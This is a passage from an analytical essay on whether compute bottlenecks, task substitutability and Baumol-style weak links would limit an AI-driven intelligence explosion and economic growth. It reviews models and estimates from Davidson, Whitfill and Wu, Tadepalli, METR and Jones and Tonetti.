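| 0.71 | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.87 | 100 times | 15 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times | 58 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Epoch AI cited a study that estimated σ at about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch argued that a software explosion with a similar σ would end before AI became ten times more efficient. According to Davidson, economic estimates of σ range from about 0.45 to 0.87, all low enough to imply some limit.

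### Davidson's counterarguments

Some of Davidson's replies are good reasons to distrust these estimates, though they don't show that σ is higher. σ is hard to measure because the data are messy and many things change at once. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion might raise the ratio of cognitive labour to compute by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the CES function over that range.

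Davidson gives a better reason for a higher σ, which is that estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1. Charles Jones once suggested that this is because a firm that suddenly has more workers can't use them well at first but eventually finds ways of working that suit them. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise AI research in days or weeks instead of years. In an extreme case, enough of them could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning and replace the computer that would normally run it. This would be absurdly inefficient, but it shows that compute is not essential in principle. Reorganising may not be that fast in practice, because the AI systems would presumably need experiments to find out which ways of working were better.

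The economic estimates are also about having more workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would produce smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. That would be a large effect from quality alone, although eight guesses are weak evidence.

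A more important reply is that research depends on experiments rather than on compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs can grow even if the hardware does not. Sceptics answer that researchers learn the most from experiments close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms do not allow more of these because the largest models grow too. Davidson thinks researchers could often extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. This is strong evidence against a strict limit but weaker evidence against a mild one, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period,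 and that growth may have hidden the effect.

Davidson also argues that the economic estimates imply implausibly low speed limits. He finds a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With unlimited superintelligent labour, a company could optimise every piece of its software, design much better experiments and stop failing ones early. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so σ for manufacturing may be a poor guide to σ for AI research. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But this range depends on his assumption about compute's share of costs. If that share is two-thirds, a limit of 30 times requires a σ of about 0.89. The argument also relies on intuitions about a situation nobody has experienced, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe in a low limit.

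His last counterargument is that there are many routes to better AI, and the compute objection fails if even one of them doesn't need a lot more compute. Large experiments might turn out to be unnecessary, or companies might make progress by improving the software around their models or by having AI produce training data.

Davidson thinks compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages, because the result is similar for any σ between 0.83 and 1 until cognitive labour has grown a great deal. But under his formula, the results seem to diverge fairly soon. With a thousand times more cognitive labour, progress would be about 10 times faster at a σ of 0.83 and 32 times faster at a σ of 1. With 100,000 times more, it would be 20 times faster at 0.83 and 316 times faster at 1.

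Davidson, who wrote the most detailed reply to the compute objection, still thinks a software intelligence explosion probably won't happen. He puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent, and defines it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) in less than a year and without more hardware. A smaller explosion would be more likely and might still be extremely disruptive.

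### What four laboratories' spending shows

Neither side had an estimate of σ for AI research itself until Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their theory, if σ is above 1, a software explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, AI progress can explode only if each improvement in algorithms makes the next one easier even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they think is implausible.

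They infer σ from how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher. For a company that minimises its costs,

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

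They then replace research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, which is research compute divided by training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ can't be below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

The estimates differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper but the largest models need a hundred times more calculations, an experiment close to that size costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute over these years. If the relevant input is calculations, that share grew as the input became cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace staff. If it is frontier experiments,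 the share grew as they became more expensive relative to staff, as one would expect if companies could not do without them.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and the data are too weak to decide. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, whereas Davidson thinks it fell. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which partly explains why that equation fits the data so closely.

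The higher estimate of σ is not very stable either. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in their own theory, whether an explosion is plausible depends on whether σ is above or below 1. The difference may matter less in practice. If compute is half of costs, a σ of 0.89 still allows progress to become nearly 300 times faster, and most people would call that an explosion even if the acceleration eventually stopped.

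Better evidence would come from giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment, as well as a cheaper survey that asks research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, studies a different use of compute, the inference that runs AI systems doing research. His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much output it gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. If an AI system writes better code with the same compute, this counts as efficiency, because it could already do the task.

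The distinction matters because many weak researchers cannot do the work of a good one. Earlier models of AI research treated all researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that in such a model, enough first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In his model, research consists of many tasks that all matter, with a σ of 0.61 between them. People can do every task, and AI can do only some. If there are L human researchers and the available compute does the work of X more, the total research effort R has two limits:

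$$R \le L + X \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The first limit is the size of the whole workforce. The second is what people can achieve by concentrating on the tasks left to them while AI does the others for free. If AI can do half of the tasks, the second limit is about 6 times what people could do alone, and if it can do 90 percent, about 370 times. But if the company has only enough compute for ten AI workers per person, the first limit keeps its research effort below 11 times the human level in either case.

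Improving efficiency alone therefore stops helping once people can't keep up with the tasks left to them, and improving capability alone stops helping because the same number of AI workers must cover more tasks. A software explosion needs both to improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the slower of the two determines the long-run pace.

Tadepalli writes the two conditions as rates of return:

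$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

The first is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. When it is above 1, doubling the research done so far more than doubles the AI workforce, which is enough to achieve the next doubling. Recently, AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold each year, and staff numbers at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold each year. In logarithmic terms, these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

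The second condition does the same for capability. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The horizon grows at rate g<sub>h</sub>, doubling every 131 days, and a share s of that growth, about 46 percent, comes from software. The number k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. He sets it at 1.31, which means that each doubling of the horizon automates 60 percent of the remaining human work. These values give a return of 3.45.

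He then repeats the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range based on published estimates.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) |
| Capability return | 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) |
| Both above 1, so an explosion occurs | 49 percent of simulations |
| Only capability above 1 | 37 percent |
| Only efficiency above 1 | 7 percent |
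| Neither above 1 | 7 percent |
| Efficiency is the lower of the two | 80 percent |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the bottleneck. If he is right, the weak link in AI research is the cost of running AI rather than an ability that AI lacks. His model also weakens one version of the weakest-link argument. In it, people always keep some tasks, yet progress can still explode as long as their share shrinks quickly enough.

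### What the two conditions leave out

The efficiency return is so close to 1 that small changes in the inputs reverse the result. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, one of which is only 0.09 a year, about a tenth of each of the others. Without it, the return would be about 1.2. If research effort instead includes experiment compute, which has grown faster than staff, effort grows at about 1.15 a year and the return falls to 0.8. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

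The very low estimate comes from a study of training efficiency, which rose about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that help only in large training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, and the remaining factor of 2.6 did not depend on scale. If future improvements are similar, holding hardware fixed would remove most of their benefit. Cunningham and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that companies may have looked for methods that suited bigger computers because they expected to have them, and that with fixed hardware they might look for other methods.

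The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the bottleneck that Davidson and his critics argue about. Even if both returns are above 1, progress could still stall for lack of experiments. Tadepalli describes his paper as a theory of how AI labour could contribute to an explosion rather than a full account. AI that chooses research directions much better than any person might also make an explosion more likely, but the model counts this only as greater efficiency at one task.

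The model also leaves out much of the weakest-link problem because it assumes AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, so no short task can hold research up for long. But AI has much shorter horizons for operating a computer through its screen than for programming, and the Cochrane reviews needed a human expert partly because the AI could not send an e-mail. AI may also be unable to do some short research tasks. The capability return of 3.45 is therefore probably too high, though it would have to fall by more than two-thirds before capability became the bottleneck.

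### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive each improvement in AI makes AI research. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three numbers. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. The first number is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They set it at 1, close to Tadepalli's efficiency return. The second is how much research effort grows with each extra point on the index, which is unknown. The third is how many points an improvement in algorithms adds, which they set at 6.5. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

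For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain itself. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers faster at all. Anthropic's researchers have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point. The loop was therefore not yet sustaining itself, although they believe the gain per point has been rising.

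They also explain how the loop could accelerate and then stall instead of leading to an explosion. One possible cause is that AI might help improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, in which case the remaining processes would limit the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes. Another is that some improvements have a natural ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better engineering can at most double its speed on that chip.

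Research might also accelerate only in areas where results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in every area. AI could then quickly get better at improving its own algorithms without becoming much better at most other jobs.

### How much faster AI research has become

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research differ by almost a factor of ten. The estimates for 2024 to mid-2026 come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the October figures from METR.

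| What was measured | Increase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | Company data |
| Productivity of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates |
| Productivity of Anthropic researchers with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Researchers' own estimates |
| Productivity of Anthropic staff with its best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls |
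| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve, since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Benchmark index |

Only the last row measures how fast the models themselves improve, which is what matters for takeoff. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They compared recent progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval for the speedup is 1.5 to 2.8 times, and METR judges overall that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

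The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster. METR is less sure how much came from AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate as 80 percent. People still ran the research in October and mostly used AI as an assistant.

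There are several reasons for caution. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4-fold, according to Bot Mutiny, and different methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where progress is probably fastest. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. New methods can also speed up progress even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so they can't easily explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

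Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the information METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR's estimate also depends partly on newer models that Anthropic has not released, which is why it is higher than Anthropic's own estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model.

Even with these doubts, the increase in the pace of progress is much smaller than the increases that individual employees report. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast. But Amdahl's law also predicts a large gap. If part of the work originally took about 55 percent of the time, and AI made that part 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go twice as fast.

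Anthropic's staff reported in September that Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. They divided the research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the time people spent on it. The company's own models rated how far AI had automated each kind, so the figure may be biased. If AI had made that 26 percent instantaneous and changed nothing else, research would have gone only about 1.35 times faster. Most of a twofold speedup would have to come from work that people still led.

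The polls are weak evidence that the loop has started to sustain itself. At 15 percent a point, a model 16 points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have to make researchers roughly ten times as productive for the loop to sustain itself, and Anthropic's staff now report being twelve times as productive. But their newest internal model is probably more than 16 points ahead, which raises the requirement, and self-reported speed is a poor measure of a company's research output.

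In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi draws a much stronger conclusion, arguing that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

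The extrapolation assumes that AI will keep taking over the remaining steps as quickly as it took over the earlier ones, which the figures so far can't show. In the CES examples, growth in the first year was almost the same with or without a weak link that would soon end it. If 45 percent of the original work at Anthropic is unaffected by AI, making the rest faster couldn't raise the pace above about 2.2 times the old pace. An increase to three or four times the old pace would therefore be much stronger evidence against the weakest-link argument than the first doubling was, because AI would have to be speeding up the steps that now limit the pace.

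## Whether the economy would wait for its slowest tasks

AI could become far better than people at research and still change the economy slowly, because most of what people buy also depends on work that AI can't yet do. A country full of brilliant AI scientists would still need electricians, nurses and farmland. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how quickly AI will progress.

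### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Suppose a worker can make ten shirts or give ten haircuts in a day, and people want one haircut for every shirt. Half the workers then make shirts and half cut hair. If a new machine lets a worker make 100 shirts a day, ten out of every eleven workers end up cutting hair, and the economy produces about 1.8 times as much of both. If shirts took no labor at all, all the workers could cut hair, but output would still only double.

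Barbers' pay also has to rise, or they would leave to make shirts. Haircuts therefore become more expensive relative to shirts even though barbers work no differently, which economists call the cost disease. The name is a little misleading, since everyone in the example is better off, but future growth now depends almost entirely on haircuts.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They wanted to explain why growth and the share of income going to machines had both been fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, although an earlier model of automation implied that both should rise. In their model, two forces push machines' share in opposite directions:

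$$\frac{\text{machines' share}}{\text{people's share}} = \left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}$$

Here β is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Automating more tasks raises machines' share, but adding capital lowers it when σ is below 1, because machine-made goods become cheap and people do not buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. At σ = 0.5, for example, raising β from a half to two-thirds would quadruple the ratio, and quadrupling capital per worker would reverse that increase.

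If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can grow steadily while machines' share of income settles at around a third, leaving people about two-thirds even as the share of tasks they do shrinks towards zero. So 150 years of steady growth are compatible with a great deal of automation, and they don't show that AI will be unimportant. They also don't show that weak links kept growth steady. People may instead have invented new tasks about as fast as machines took over old ones, an explanation the three economists credit to Acemoglu and Restrepo.

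### Estimates of how easily tasks replace one another

The cost disease is severe only if σ is low, and nobody can measure σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti therefore rely on studies of a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 and two other studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits on σ because the studies capture two responses to rising wages. Firms can spend more on the tasks that machines already do, and they can give machines new tasks. σ describes only the first response.

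Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use 0.5 instead. That value originally comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and they acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

Computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, which also suggests that σ is below 1 but gives little indication of how far below. When an input is a small part of costs, its share changes roughly in proportion to its relative price raised to the power 1 − σ. If computing had become a hundred times cheaper and firms had found no new uses for it, a σ of 0.3 would have cut its share by a factor of 25, but the actual fall was less than a third.

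Jones and Tonetti would attribute the difference to the many new tasks that firms gave to computers over those years. But a σ of about 0.92 would produce the same fall with no new uses. The data on computers therefore fit either severe weak links with rapid automation or very mild weak links.

### What unlimited cognitive work would add

Jones and Tonetti considered extreme cases in which AI does some work infinitely well and nothing else changes. The gains were limited to about 2 percent of GDP for software and, depending on σ, between 19 and 50 percent for cognitive work.

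The second result depends on what counts as cognitive work as well as on σ. In a calculation from Jones's journal essay, as reported by Conversable Economist, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same gain at a σ of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor attributes to a later draft of the Jones and Tonetti paper. At 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent, and at 0.5 GDP would double.

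| Share of costs made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| One third (half of labour) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| One half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times |

Unlimited cognitive work would be a complete takeoff by any measure of capability, since it would include every scientific idea that thought alone could produce. But GDP might still rise less than it does in a normal decade. This possible gap is the strongest reason to expect an economic takeoff to lag behind one in capability.

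However, the calculation holds the other tasks fixed, even though unlimited AI engineers could improve them by designing better robots and cheaper power plants. It also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks, making 95 percent of the economy infinitely productive at a σ of 0.3 would raise output about 72-fold rather than 3.6-fold. The static cases show that an advance in one part of the economy is not enough, but they can't be used to predict how long the other parts will take to change.

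### Two simulations of the coming decades

To study timing, Jones and Tonetti let automation and growth affect each other. In their model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas. Ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so firms give machines more tasks. This raises output and pays for more research. The stock of ideas Q grows according to

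$$\dot{Q} = \bar{q}\,R^{\lambda}Q^{\phi}$$

where R is research spending, λ is 1 and φ is −2. With these values, each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

They run the model with two rates of improvement. One continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, in which machines improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. The other assumes the whole economy behaves like the computer sector, where the gap was 9.5 points.

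| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | More than double by 2040 |
| Growth explosion | After 2100, if at all | Around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

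In Jones's May slides, growth reaches 13 percent in the fast simulation, up from 9.6 percent in the March version.

An economy growing at 13 percent a year doubles in under six years. That would be extraordinary, but it is slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. The fast simulation reaches a four-year doubling later, as growth rises towards infinity. It would still count as a slow takeoff under his definition, because growth rises smoothly and the economy doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

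The dates in the fast simulation deserve some scepticism because it begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, while actual US growth has stayed near its usual 2 percent. If the whole economy started to behave like the computer sector now or later, the explosion would come after 2060, unless AI improved machines even faster than the computer sector did.

The slow simulation is also less stable than it looks. Jones and Tonetti show that long-run growth depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly each increase in output feeds the next one. If Φ is below 1 and the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth eventually settles at

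$$g = \frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi}$$

where n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. The slow simulation has a Φ of 0.95, so its growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, although getting there takes centuries. The fast simulation has a Φ of about 2.

They also give an approximation that links Φ to the data:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_{\ell} + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g_Y}$$

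Here people improve at 0.5 percent a year, x is the yearly rate of automation, and total output grows at 3 percent. With x at 1.7 percent, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 gives a Φ of about 1.3, and growth explodes. Lowering σ to 0.2 gives a Φ of 0.88 and long-run growth of about 7 percent. Halving x with σ at 0.3 gives a Φ of 0.57, and growth settles at a little over 1 percent. All of these values are within the range of uncertainty, so the model supports a slow start much better than any particular long-run outcome.

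### Three assumptions about the last tasks

The outcome also depends on whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti had no data on this, so they tried three assumptions.

| Assumption about the last tasks | Long-run growth | Who earns the income |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of tasks always need people | Falls to 0.5% a year | Almost all goes to workers |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | 19% a year in the slow simulation, an explosion in the fast one | About 36% goes to the owners of machines |
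| Machines can do every task | Explodes | All goes to the owners of machines |

If some tasks always need people, everything else eventually becomes so cheap that they account for nearly all spending. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Workers would do very well, because only their labour would still be scarce.

If machines can do every task, the economy no longer depends on anything that improves slowly. Machines build more machines, which also keep getting better, and nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating. The outcome under the intermediate assumption is harder to predict because people do fewer and fewer tasks, but each remaining task becomes more valuable.

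In the slow simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. An economist in 2090 could have excellent data on growth and still not know whether the economy was heading for an explosion or for near stagnation. So the lack of a boom today is poor evidence about where automation ends.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* gives a numerical example in which physical tasks cause the delay. Machines automate cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The 80-year gap follows from assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing power and that the supply of computing power grows about 22 percent a year. If the supply quadrupled every year, the gap would be under 12 years. The example shows how a large difference in difficulty could cause a long delay, but the length of the delay is little more than a guess.

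### Whether AI would change the model's parameters

Jones and Tonetti estimate most of their parameters from decades when the economy changed gradually. At the four dates they use between 1950 and 2023, machines' share of costs was between 33 and 42 percent. A σ that fits small movements within that range may be wrong for an economy in which machines do nearly everything. Firms might find substitutes that nobody has needed before, or they might find that certain tasks have no substitute at all. The evidence on computers covers a much larger change in price, but computers are a small part of the economy, and their falling share is compatible with a wide range of values of σ.

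Coey makes a broader version of this objection. He doubts that the process that produces ideas would stay the same once AI can search and combine earlier research. In the model, this would mean a higher λ or φ, and a modest change would have a large effect. If φ rose from −2 to −1, maintaining the growth rate of ideas each time their stock doubled would take four times as much research instead of eight. In the slow simulation, Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, so growth would eventually explode.

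He also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas. Research in the model draws on ordinary output, so the weak links that hold back the economy hold back AI research equally. A company's AI systems can't get ahead of the economy by improving their own software, as they might in a software intelligence explosion. The model therefore can't show whether capability could take off before the economy does, because its assumptions rule that out.

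Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment. This seems less important than it sounds, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do, and their numbers already grow with investment. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, and whether they could is the point in dispute.

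His suggestion about people who work with AI is more damaging. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines either take over a task or have no effect on how well people do it. But a nurse with a good diagnostic system may become a better nurse. In the model, people improve at 0.5 percent a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. If AI raised that to 3 percent, growth would never fall below about 3 percent, even if some tasks needed people forever.

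### Removing a task instead of automating it

The model also has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat new methods as new ways to do the tasks already on the list. For example, farmers once tilled the soil by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with GPS-guided tractors.

Sometimes, though, a new method removes the task. Many American farmers no longer till. They plant with drills that cut into unploughed ground, and they control weeds with herbicide. These farms don't need a machine that is good at tilling.

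The historical data don't show how often this happens, because ChatGPT's list left out any task that firms had stopped needing since 1950. Jones and Tonetti's measure of past automation therefore excludes one of the main ways around a weak link. It is unclear how much difference this makes, because a redesign can also create new weak links. No-till farming, for example, depends on herbicide that earlier farmers did not need.

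Jones and Tonetti considered extending their model to include new goods that need new tasks. They found that this made the model much more complicated but left many of its predictions the same, and they recommend it for future research. In their setting, adding essential tasks can easily lower output, because each new task can hold back the rest.

### General-purpose robots

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, fast enough to double the economy in under three years. His forecast differs almost entirely because he expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by about 2030, whereas he reads the slow simulation as implying they will arrive in the 2040s or later. He thinks robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining obstacles are fairly ordinary hardware engineering problems.

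If he is right about robots, the long tail of slow tasks in the historical data would be a poor guide to future automation. Past machines took over one task at a time, so the hardest tasks could remain unautomated for decades. A robot that could learn any job from a short demonstration would take over many of these tasks at once.

But the evidence for 2030 is thin. He relies on METR's time horizons and argues that the same trend extends to physical tasks, but self-driving was the one field in METR's comparison where the gap was clearly widening. Jones uses self-driving as his example of delay. Driverless cars finished a desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than 20 years later most cars still have drivers. Factories would also have to build millions of capable robots before the robots could replace much labour.

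Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is partly right. If the slowest part of the economy were electricity, machines could build more power stations, and growth would not have to wait for people to improve. But σ would still determine how much a shortage of electricity reduced output in the meantime. Some inputs are also harder to expand than electricity. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that changes in organisations and politics can be a limit too.

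### Work that people may keep

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks they think people will do for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Rewiring is difficult for robots because every old building is different. A negotiator's value depends partly on whether the other side trusts them. In other jobs, the law requires a licensed person to approve decisions, however good the machine is.

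Radiology is Jones's favourite example of how these tasks protect a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a driverless car replaces the whole job.

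Legal and trust-based limits seem less likely than physical ones to keep the economy slow permanently. Governments can change rules, and people may come to trust a system that has worked well for years. These limits could still cause long delays, and countries that removed them sooner would grow faster.

It also matters whether the rest of the economy needs the task. A battery factory needs wiring but not professional football. Bayesian Investor thinks that tasks such as dementia care might stay human without slowing industrial growth, and this seems right for production. The slow task would still hold down growth in total GDP if people spent most of their income on it, much as haircuts did in the shirt example. But the economy could still build factories, robots and weapons very quickly. The Jones and Tonetti model can't represent this difference, because it combines every task into one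 output with a single σ.

### Jones's essay and the faster scenarios

Jones (2026) gives a less technical account of his views in an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*. He describes two scenarios for the next 25 to 30 years. In one, AI improves its own software, helps design robots and, in some models, eventually pushes growth above 10 percent a year. In the other, AI is one more general-purpose technology. AI could still have a large effect in the second scenario, because new ideas are getting harder to find and growth might have slowed without it. Jones expects an outcome between the two, with growth perhaps exceeding 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the weak links.

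The translation also includes a disclosure that Anthropic approached Jones about a job once the essay was in proofs, and that he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the company since 30 June 2026. He had made the weak-link argument for years before that, so the job can't explain it. The job is more relevant to his later work, such as the paper with Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September.

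That paper contains a much faster scenario than the simulations with Tonetti. Korinek and colleagues compare three possible paths to 2030.

| | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows 15 percent that year. Workers receive 45 percent of all income, down from 60 percent today, and unemployment among cognitive workers reaches almost 20 percent. Pay for cognitive work is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs, such as construction, is 34 percent higher. The rising pay outside cognitive work is another example of Baumol's cost disease, but it happens within a few years.

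Korinek and colleagues do not offer these scenarios as predictions and attach no probabilities to them. But the extreme scenario uses a σ of 0.5, so it has weak links throughout. Growth reaches 15 percent because AI takes over cognitive tasks very quickly, and the gain is still well short of any ceiling. Hardly any of the gain comes from faster research. In their model, physical tasks still hold research back, and faster research adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity. They leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so they consider their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is the main reason their scenarios stop at 2030.

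Other economists disagree just as widely. Jones and Tonetti cite one estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade and another that it will add 0.7. Yet the Associated Press's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports on a July open letter in which economists and some technology executives warn of a possible transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. So the weak-link argument has not persuaded economists as a group that the effects will be small.

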